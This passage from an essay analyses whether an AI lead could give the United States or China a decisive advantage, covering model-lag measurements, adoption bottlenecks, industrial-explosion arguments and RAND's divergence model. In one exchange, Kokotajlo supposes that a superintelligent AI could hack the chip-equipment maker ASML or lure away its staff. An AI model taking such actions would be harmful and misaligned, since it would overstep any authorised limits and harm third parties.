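|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models, on many tests | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best open and closed models, on many tests | 4 on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, on nine tests | 8 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 |
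| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, on hacking | 6 to 7 |

Some of the variation comes from how each organisation measures the lag. For every day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To pass this test, an open model needed to come out ahead in only 5 per cent of statistical simulations. Requiring it to have the higher score would raise the average lag from four months to six. Epoch AI also measures the lag from the date a better closed model overtook the matched one, whereas UK AISI measures it from the matched model's release. If an open model equals a closed one that was released nine months ago and remained the best until five months ago, the lag is five months by Epoch AI's method and nine by UK AISI's.

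The choice of tests matters even more. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public. V4 Pro nearly equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions, but scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78 per cent on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so Epoch AI warns that its own figure may be too low.

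Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, shows how widely one model's results can vary between tests. On one general index, it beat GPT-5.5 and trailed only the two newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on a test in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, so China was advancing, but it had not caught up in hacking.

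### Percentages and months

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, gives a much smaller number. It says that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. This figure comes from Arena, a website that asks people to vote for the better of two models' answers and turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 39 points ahead of Dola-Seed 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance (Fortune, 2026).

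On the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. They preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, its smaller and cheaper version, at about the same rate, according to Epoch AI. The lead as a percentage of Claude's rating means very little. Claude's rating was 1,503, so the lead was about 2.6 per cent, but it would fall to 1.6 per cent if Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, with no change in the votes.

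The gap between the models is wider on harder tasks. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task in April were about 12 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro could solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Most questions people ask a chatbot are not that hard, so voters may barely notice a difference that would matter a lot in research or hacking.

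Even a perfect measure of the capability gap between two models would not show how many months the follower is behind. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates that GLM-5.2 matched an American model only 3.4 months older. Yet GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index he uses when the best American model scored 60, because the frontier had advanced so much in that time. The nine-point gap matters to a customer choosing between the two models, but a government that fears a winner-take-all outcome should care more about the lag in months, because that is how long the leader has to use its advantage.

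The published lags also give only the age of the American models that Chinese companies have just matched, so they don't show how long it will take to match the newest ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen, and it warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them. The time needed to copy past breakthroughs has varied widely. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4 but only four months to follow o1 with a capable reasoning model.

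### Is the leader faster?

The prize is winner-take-all only if the leader can make its advantage last before the follower catches up. A lag of four to eight months would probably leave time for the hacking Aschenbrenner describes, but not for his robot factories. However, the outcome depends on the lag at the time of the breakthrough, which could be longer or shorter than today's.

The leader could lengthen the lag by keeping its best model private, because followers could not train on the model's answers and might not know there was anything to copy. If the leader hides a breakthrough for four months and its rivals then need six months to reproduce it, the leader has had a ten-month lead, but the lag measured from the public release is only six months. K3's poor hacking results may be an early sign of this. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain them. The public versions of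 American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so there would be few good answers to learn from. But K3 came out only three months after the April jumps, so an ordinary lag would explain the results equally well.

A shortage of chips could also matter most once AI systems do the research, because a follower with fewer chips would then have fewer researchers as well as less compute for training. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls hold Chinese companies back. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening. Beyond the next few years it is harder to predict, since China may learn to make better chips. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips despite the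 export controls.

A visible breakthrough shows rivals that a method works, as o1 did for reasoning models. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after Roger Bannister's first sub-four-minute mile in May 1954, which John Landy beat 46 days later. Some companies that followed o1 used several times less compute to train their own reasoning models. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, sees the same cycle in each era of language models. One company jumps ahead, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes.

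A breakthrough would also make rivals try harder. The lags in the table date from a period when China was not devoting itself to a race for superintelligence. If Beijing saw the United States pulling away, it could direct its spies to steal the model and pool chips that are now spread across many companies. If a new training run takes three months, as Epoch AI supposes, even a follower that understood the method at once would need at least three months to match the leader's model, unless it stole it.

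The leader also has to give up some secrecy to benefit from its lead. An AI company needs customers to pay for its data centres, and every customer is a possible route for distillation. A government could pay instead and keep the model hidden, but using it for a cyberattack or a new weapon would reveal that something had changed. Secrecy is therefore most useful before the leader acts. A leader could keep a two-month plan secret for nearly all of that time, but a five-year plan would require hiding a growing industry from a rival that has often caught up within a year.

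I think the case for a winner-take-all prize is weak if the leader needs years to use its advantage, and much stronger if it needs only weeks.

Hacking is the most likely example of an advantage that works within weeks, but that advantage may also be short-lived. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Three months earlier, K3 had failed a different and probably harder test of the same skill.

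A follower can match the leader's best model and still be behind if it has far fewer chips. It might be able to find and repair the flaws in its own software, and so blunt an attack, but not to match the leader's research or output. *Against racing to AGI* points out in a footnote that if the leader cannot strike decisively in the meantime, the losers "may catch up in time", which makes losing the race much less frightening.

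## From AI capability to national power

A country does not become more powerful just by inventing something. Scientists in a few British laboratories discovered penicillin and showed that it could cure infections. But supplying an army with the drug required an industry, and American companies made most of the penicillin that Allied troops took to Normandy in 1944.

AI companies can train an excellent model in months, but the model makes their country richer or stronger only when factories, hospitals, power companies and government offices change how they work to use it. If those changes take years, a lead of four to eight months may matter little. The country that is behind may also adopt the technology faster.

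### Ding's theory of adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that power shifts towards the country that is quickest to spread general-purpose technologies through its economy. These technologies, such as electricity, have so many uses that they eventually change most industries, so a country that adopts one widely becomes more productive in nearly all of them. Ding disagrees with the many historians who explain the rise of great powers by their leading sectors, new industries in which one country out-innovates the others and takes the early profits. A country that dominates a leading sector does very well in only one industry, and only for a while.

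Ding's most relevant case is the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Ding credits American success largely to machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that parts became interchangeable. American manufacturers used these tools to make sewing machines, bicycles, farm equipment and many other products. European engineers could match the best American ones, but the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use the tools in ordinary factories. If leading sectors determined economic leadership, Germany would have been a strong candidate, because its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes and its chemists were the best in the world.

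If Ding is right, the number of people who can get AI working in a hospital or a warehouse may matter more than the number of frontier researchers. This would not necessarily favour China. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argues that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies, although Chinese policy puts more emphasis on adoption.

Ding's theory is based on only three industrial revolutions. It also fits best when the new technology spreads easily across borders, as machine tools did. A country can't adopt an AI model that its rival keeps secret. But if Chinese companies continue to match American models within months, China will usually have something nearly as good to adopt.

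### The slow electrification of factories

Adopting a technology can take much longer than its advantages would suggest. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known example, the electrification of American factories, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882. At the end of the century, electric motors still drove less than 5 per cent of the machinery in American factories, and they did not drive more than half of it until the 1920s.

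In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the others. Much of the delay was rational, because this change often required a new factory and it made no sense to demolish a profitable old one.

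A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like the owner who replaced only the engine. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread gradually for reasons like David's. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their work, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the innovation that turns it into products and the diffusion of those products through society. In his example, language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals then use the editor to build simple apps, and much later people might adapt to having software tailored to each of them. He stresses that the gap between models and products is big, and that tests of a model do not measure whether a product is useful.

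Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improving AI would follow this pattern too. Their later guide to AI as Normal Technology argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot overcome them by improving itself. For example, a model might become ten times better at designing drugs over a weekend, but its drugs would still have to be tested in laboratories and on patients, then approved by a regulator.

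### How bottlenecks cap the gains

Suppose a process takes 100 days, and AI can speed up the work that fills 80 of them. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, it takes eight days and the whole process takes 28, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the process could never become more than five times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

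Suppose instead that AI is only ten times faster, but someone halves the remaining 20 days. The process then takes 18 days. That is 5.6 times faster than before, and shorter than the 20 days it would take with infinitely fast AI alone. Once its AI is good, a country can gain more by speeding up its slowest steps than by improving the AI further.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026), estimates that a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Suppose a company needs a year to design a product and then has to build a factory for it, which takes eight months in China and 24 in the United States. Suppose also that AI makes the design work ten times faster but doesn't speed up construction.

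| Country | Design (months) | Construction (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States without AI | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| United States with AI | 1.2 | 24 | 25.2 |
| China without AI | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| China with AI | 1.2 | 8 | 9.2 |

In this example, China finishes five months earlier without AI than the United States does with it. When both have AI, the American project takes 2.7 times as long as the Chinese one, compared with 1.8 times when neither does. Construction time matters more as AI gets better at design. The American disadvantage would be much smaller if the company could convert an existing plant. Denain and Rivière say converting a car plant in the United States can take as little as six to ten months.

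Energy, drug trials and military procurement have similar bottlenecks. A new data centre has to wait for power lines and generators. A drug trial that follows patients for two years takes at least two years, even if AI designed the drug. An army that buys equipment through an annual budget may have to wait until the next year to buy a drone that AI has already designed.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same steps, so the limit of five applies only to the old process, which good adopters eventually replace. AI might choose better drugs, so that fewer trials fail, or design a product that existing factories can make. The factory owners David describes gained most when they stopped organising the work around the shafts.

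### What adoption looks like in 2026

We should expect AI to have its largest effect on software, since software needs no factories and programmers were among the first to adopt AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

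The first generation of tools suggests code as the developer types, the second writes and edits code alongside the developer, and the third works alone until it finishes a task. The table shows how much more developers produced with all three.

| What the study measured | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a program) | 2.5 |
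| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. On the standard formula, if code and human review start out equally important, doubling the code raises output by about 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

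More software may not mean more useful software either. The economists found a moderate increase in new apps across four large marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for themselves, where AI might be doing the most good, and it counts releases without measuring how much each one improves the product. Still, if a seventeenfold increase in code leads to so few extra releases, we should be cautious about inferring national power from what AI can do.

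The figures for other firms are similar. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent, though the effect may have grown among those firms.

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to US Census figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would be using it in nearly five more years. Adoption often speeds up partway through, so this is not a forecast.

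### China's emphasis on adoption

China's cabinet, the State Council, set national targets for AI adoption in its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Sinification's *Industrial Maximalism* describes the economist Lu Feng's view that China's industrial base will help it develop better AI as well as use it. Factories that adopt AI would show developers what works in practice, developers would improve the models, and the factories would then find more uses for them.

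But China may not meet its target. *Advanced Manufacturing*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, cites Chinese state-affiliated sources as saying that only 37 per cent of the country's manufacturers had reached a basic level of digitalisation by 2022, and only 4 per cent were at the leading edge. These figures are old, and Chinese industry has changed quickly since, but they support Ding's doubts about how well China spreads technology beyond its best firms. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or about 37 per cent of the population. The American figure of 22 per cent counts firms, so the two can't be compared directly.

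China's advantage is clearer in the physical economy. According to the two governments' statistics, China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, while American power plants generated about 4,300. China accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing output by value added, and the United States for about 17 per cent, according to the World Bank. The International Federation of Robotics reports that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States.

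Tobin (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, calls manufacturing China's key strategic advantage and thinks it would let China outproduce the United States in a long war. If factories and electricity are the bottlenecks, China has more of both, though this doesn't prove that it will use AI well.

### The industrial explosion

Every technology in the historical cases needed people to install it, but AGI might not. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. People had to work out how to rearrange factories around electric motors, whereas AGI could read the manuals, study the workflow, rewrite the software and train the staff. AGI would also undermine Ding's explanation of American success, since a country with AGI would not be short of ordinary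 engineers.

AGI might even overcome the physical bottlenecks. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, use the term "industrial explosion" for very fast growth in which AI and robots build more robots and factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues in detail that this could happen without superintelligence or any new technology.

He first argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that machines under competent control can already do skilled physical work. Human operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. The robots would also be cheap. If a robot cost $30,000 and worked around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour, it would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

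Binder then estimates how fast such an economy could grow, using the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to produce more of the same goods. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because they lack the workers for many more factories. An economy that could manufacture its own workers could reinvest nearly everything. Binder calculates that with 2017 production methods, its physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. If it reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months.

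This would not start at once. Binder expects total economic output to take several years to double after AGI arrives, because robots and the machine tools to make them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then only two to double again. According to Denain and Rivière, the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the current supply of precision gears would allow only about 500,000 a year. They estimate that if demand rose enormously at the end of 2027, factories could plausibly be making five to ten million a year by the end of 2030. They assume that people run the expansion, so AGI might do it faster.

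Binder responds to the bottleneck argument by arguing that workers can move to the tasks AI can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone whose job AI had taken could do that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is the same arithmetic as before, so if people had to do a fifth of the work, production could grow at most fivefold. But a country that produced five times as much as its rival would be enormously powerful, so the prize could be large even with a cap on growth.

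Binder's answer works less well for delays that extra workers cannot shorten. More nurses could run more drug trials at once, but they could not finish a two-year trial in a month. Binder replies that slow adoption would only postpone the explosion, and that a few years are "a rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a reasonable reply about whether the explosion will happen, but a less reasonable one about which country will benefit, because a few years is much longer than the lead either country is likely to have.

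The premise that AI could do all the necessary physical work is also unproven. Binder acknowledges that current systems are not close to AGI. Robots that can fold laundry in a demonstration are still a long way from building a steelworks, and his tables don't show how long it would take to develop ones that can. But if AI does become able to do this work, historical rates of adoption will be a poor guide to what happens next.

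### Which country would it favour?

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. The first of the three phases they describe would help China most. In that phase, AI would direct human workers because there would not yet be enough robots, and China has the world's largest manufacturing workforce, according to TRAILS's *AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When and Where Goods Are Made*. China would also enter the robot phase with more factories. Denain and Rivière note that Chinese robot makers work close to their suppliers and customers, so they can improve their designs quickly.

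Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times as much production. But an eight-month head start means only about 1.6 times as much, and China's manufacturing output is already about 1.7 times America's. If the United States began the explosion eight months early and both countries then grew at the same rate, China would still produce slightly more. This calculation favors the United States because it assumes annual doubling starts immediately. In Binder's account, the US economy would still be in the slow first years of the explosion when China began.

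The United States would have some important advantages, though. It could work with its allies. According to World Bank figures, the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea together have about as much manufacturing output as China. Robots would also need AI to control them, and American companies have far more AI chips than Chinese companies do. A country with many robots and too few chips might have to leave some robots idle or run them with less capable AI. Time's *China Dominates the Physical AI Race* says that China probably suffers from excessive competition and waste, with more than 150 humanoid robot start-ups in 2025.

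An industrial explosion would therefore favour China if it got AGI soon after the United States and had enough chips to use it. It would favour the United States if China stayed years behind, or if the shortage of chips lasted longer than the shortage of factories.

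## Whether the two economies would diverge or converge

Suppose two economies start out equal, and AI makes one grow by 10 per cent a year and the other by 5 per cent. The first is about 2.5 times as large as the second after 20 years, and 6.4 times after 40. A country can therefore become much richer than its rival without a dramatic breakthrough, but only if it keeps growing faster for decades, and something usually prevents that.

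### Why followers tend to catch up

Economists give three main reasons to expect convergence, in which the gap between a rich country and a poorer one narrows. The poorer country can imitate technologies that the richer one spent decades developing. It can trade for machines it doesn't know how to make. And investors can earn more by moving capital to a country that has little of it, because a region's first power station is worth more than its fiftieth. Japan and then China grew much faster than the United States for decades, largely by adopting technologies that already existed. The World Trade Organization argues in its *World Trade Report 2025* that this kind of catching up was possible only because the world had become more open.

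Catching up is harder if the leader speeds up. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models a country that imports its AI as closing a fixed share of its distance from the frontier each year. The share depends on factors such as its openness to trade and its workers' skills. If the country closes 10 per cent a year and the frontier advances by 2 per cent a year, it settles at about 83 per cent of the frontier. If the frontier advances by 50 per cent a year, it settles at 17 per cent. The country eventually grows as fast as the leader in both cases, but in the second it first falls much further behind. If AI speeds up invention, the size of the gap will therefore depend largely on whether it also speeds up imitation.

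### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage by growing, without attacking anyone. Large economies do not grow faster today because of their size, but Davidson thinks they could in an industrial explosion, because a country could then turn its output into more labour.

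The larger economy pulls away only if growth itself keeps speeding up, for example because more AI workers also invent better technology. Robots that build robots would not be enough, since a small country's robots could multiply as quickly as a large one's. Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one country has an output of 2 and is growing by 10 per cent a year, and its rival has an output of 1 and is growing by 5 per cent. The first country is three times as large as the second after five years and 11 times as large after nine. After ten years its output is infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but the gap could already be enormous. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

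Davidson also argues that countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the largest country would not automatically win. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries had the same AI and traded with each other, together they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Davidson thinks an AI lead could get the United States there. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. Together with its allies, it already has more than half. The United States would need a smaller share to outgrow its rival, because it would be competing only with China and the countries that kept trading with China.

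Leaving the world economy would be expensive. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leading country might accept even that if its economy was about to start doubling every year, or might separate gradually and never shrink.

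America's allies might also worry that their own bloc could split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, might hold a bloc together anyway.

He takes the spread of technology more seriously than any of these objections. After AGI, the United States would have abundant, cheap cognitive labor, but most of the world's factories and manual workers would still be in other countries. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to manufacturers in countries such as Germany, and many of the first advanced robots would then be made there. The German government could tax them, and German engineers could learn from them. To prevent this, Washington would have to block profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run.

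Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks this effort would most likely come from a coalition of the United States and its allies, which would extend today's export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. China is therefore the most likely target, and Washington has already begun the effort.

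### Would copying speed up too?

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks much less effort would be needed. In an online discussion of Davidson's article, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argues that people copy at human speed. If a foreign company needs a year to take apart and reproduce a product, a leader developing technology 100 times as fast as normal will have made a century of progress in the meantime. Spying would also get harder, because a company staffed by AI has no employees to recruit as spies.

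Davidson replies that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since a copier starts with more clues. If both became 100 times as fast, the year of reverse engineering would take less than four days. Davidson turns out to be imagining a follower that has capable AI of its own or can rent the leader's, while Kokotajlo is imagining one with nothing close to the leader's AI.

Kokotajlo and Davidson come closer to agreement about a follower whose AI is six months behind. Based on *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, Kokotajlo estimates that the follower might do research about 100 times more slowly than the leader during an intelligence explosion. Davidson grants that this could be too slow to catch up. But he expects the software explosion to end eventually, after which the follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. The follower would then have time to catch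 up if building robots and factories still took many years. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so that the leader has more than half the world's useful productive capacity before the follower's AI is good enough.

Davidson's argument is stronger if Binder is roughly right that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AGI, because an economy growing that slowly cannot turn a six-month lead into most of the world's output. Kokotajlo could still be right if superintelligence finds a much faster way to build things. He puts the chance of superintelligent AI going from the data centre to working nanotechnology in under three months at between 5 and 50 per cent.

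Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much the leader would have to pay for other companies' help. Davidson points out that ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo replies that a superintelligent AI could hack ASML, buy it or lure away its staff and suppliers. Davidson's point is weaker if the runner-up is Chinese, because export controls already stop ASML from selling its best machines to China.

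### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

Davidson makes his argument mostly in words and is open about how speculative it is. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a 2026 RAND report by Tobias Sytsma, puts many of the same forces into equations. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The term covers only economic resources, and he leaves open whether the leader could or would use them to gain political or military dominance.

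Sytsma tracks four gaps between two imagined blocs, a leader and a follower. The technology gap (T) is how much more productive the leader's technology is. The deployment gap (D) is how much more AI labour the leader has put to work. The hardware gap (H) covers the chips, data centres and electricity that run the AI, and the capital gap (K) covers all other capital, such as factories and roads. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so it is 0 if the blocs are equal, about 0.7 if the leader has twice as much, and about 4.6 if it has 100 times as much.

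| Gap | Change per year | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | λ₁T + β·min(D, H) | The gap's effect on itself, plus what the leader learns from using more AI |
| Deployment | λ₂D + ρT − τ·max(D − H, 0) | Catch-up by the follower, plus the extra use that better AI attracts, minus a brake if hardware is short |
| Hardware | λ₃H + μY | Catch-up by the follower, plus the hardware that the leader's extra income buys |
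| Capital | δ(Y − K) | Gradual investment, until the capital gap matches the income gap |

The income gap, Y, equals 0.3K + 0.7(T + D). If hardware is short, H replaces D, because AI can't produce anything without it. The leader also gets a temporary boost to T, D and H during its head start.

Suppose the leader's technology is 1.2 times as good as the follower's, and AI gives it 1.5 times as much effective labour per person. Its income starts at about 1.5 times the follower's and rises to 1.8 times once investors have built the factories to match. Sytsma runs one version of the model with gradual investment and another with immediate investment.

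The three λ terms describe how each gap would change on its own. A negative λ means the gap closes. At −0.14, half of it disappears in five years. Sytsma always makes λ₂ and λ₃ negative, so deployment and hardware gaps tend to close. But λ₁ can be positive, which means better technology helps the leader advance faster than the follower can copy it. This is how Sytsma models an intelligence explosion, and it always makes the economies diverge.

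The two economies can also diverge when λ₁ is negative. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it, better AI attracts more use, and together these effects widen the lead faster than the follower can close it. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.15, so their product is 0.0225. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the economies converge. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and they diverge.

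If hardware is short, the leader has to buy more of it before it can use more AI. The economies can diverge because the leader spends its extra income on data centres, runs more AI on them, learns from it and earns still more. In the version with instant investment, they diverge when βμ is greater than λ₁(λ₃ + μ). With λ₁ and λ₃ both at −0.15 and μ at 0.05, that requires β to be above 0.3. A chip shortage can therefore protect a leader that is rich enough to buy more chips first.

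The two economies diverge much faster in Sytsma's model than in the example of 10 per cent growth against 5 per cent. In that example, the income ratio grows by the same percentage every year. In Sytsma's model, the logarithm of the ratio grows exponentially, so the ratio is squared at regular intervals. If the interval is five years, a leader that starts twice as rich is four times as rich after five years, 16 times after ten and 256 times after 15.

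### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and followed the two economies for 20 years. The table shows the percentage of simulations in which the economies converged and the percentage in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the economies diverged more slowly.

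| Head start | Converged, instant investment | Converged, gradual investment | 100-fold gap, instant investment | 100-fold gap, gradual investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 | 24 | 46 | 39 |
| 6 months | 20 | 22 | 53 | 45 |
| 12 months | 21 | 20 | 57 | 46 |
| 24 months | 22 | 20 | 62 | 58 |

About a fifth converged regardless of how long the head start was, because the parameters determine whether the gap grows or shrinks and the head start affects only its initial size. A longer head start does make an extreme outcome within 20 years more likely.

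If the leader's economy were 100 times the size of the follower's and it spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower produced in ten. Technology was self-reinforcing in 96 per cent of the simulations that reached such a gap, and these took about ten years on average to get there. In nearly all the others, the gap depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware.

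### How far the assumptions decide the result

The table's percentages depend on how often Sytsma's random draws included the crucial feedback, so the figure of about 50 per cent is not the probability that one country will become 100 times as rich as its rival. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. About 62 per cent of that range is above zero, so around 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations diverged by construction.

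By Sytsma's totals, about 78 per cent of the simulations with self-reinforcing technology reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of those without it, more than half of which converged. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology only a 10 per cent chance, but accepted all his other assumptions, should expect a 100-fold gap about 13 per cent of the time instead of 51 per cent. We can therefore learn a good deal from the simulations about the consequences of an intelligence explosion, but almost nothing about its likelihood.

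"Divergence" can also be mild. In the simulations that diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich after 20 years. Growing about 1.3 percentage points faster each year would have the same effect. The American economy is already more than 1.3 times as large as China's at market exchange rates, and this has not decided the competition.

The size of λ₁ matters as well as its sign. If the leader's technology starts out 10 per cent better and nothing else affects it, it becomes 100 times better in about eight years when λ₁ is 0.5, but takes 39 years when λ₁ is 0.1. Sytsma's case for allowing values as high as 0.5 is shaky. He starts from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress, and assumes that only part of the benefit both reaches the wider economy and does not spread to the follower. He concludes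 that the leader's technology gap would grow by about 0.5 a year. In his equation, however, 0.5 multiplies the existing gap, so the equation matches his reasoning only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. It produces less divergence than his reasoning implies when the lead is smaller than that, and more when it is larger.

The bottom of the range, −0.30, may understate how quickly a follower can copy. At that value, the follower needs 2.3 years to close half of a technology gap. Chinese AI companies have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. If they had made all their progress by copying, a steady seven-month lag would imply a λ₁ of about −1.7, far outside Sytsma's range. They do a lot of their own research, so the true figure must be closer to zero, and an entire economy is harder to copy than a model. Still, Sytsma based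 this end of the range on how quickly ordinary research becomes obsolete, and AI research seems to spread faster than that.

A deeper problem is that λ₁ combines two opposing forces, the leader's self-improvement and the follower's copying. Choosing a positive value assumes that self-improvement outweighs copying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how long countries could keep to an agreement to restrain AI, separates the two. Its follower starts six months behind and advances both through its own research and through what spreads from the leader. A model like this could represent the possibility Davidson raises, that AI speeds up copying and invention together.

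Sytsma also keeps the strength of catch-up constant, although a follower that is far behind has more to copy. He acknowledges in a footnote that if catch-up strengthened as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but remain finite instead of growing forever.

### Could the follower stop it?

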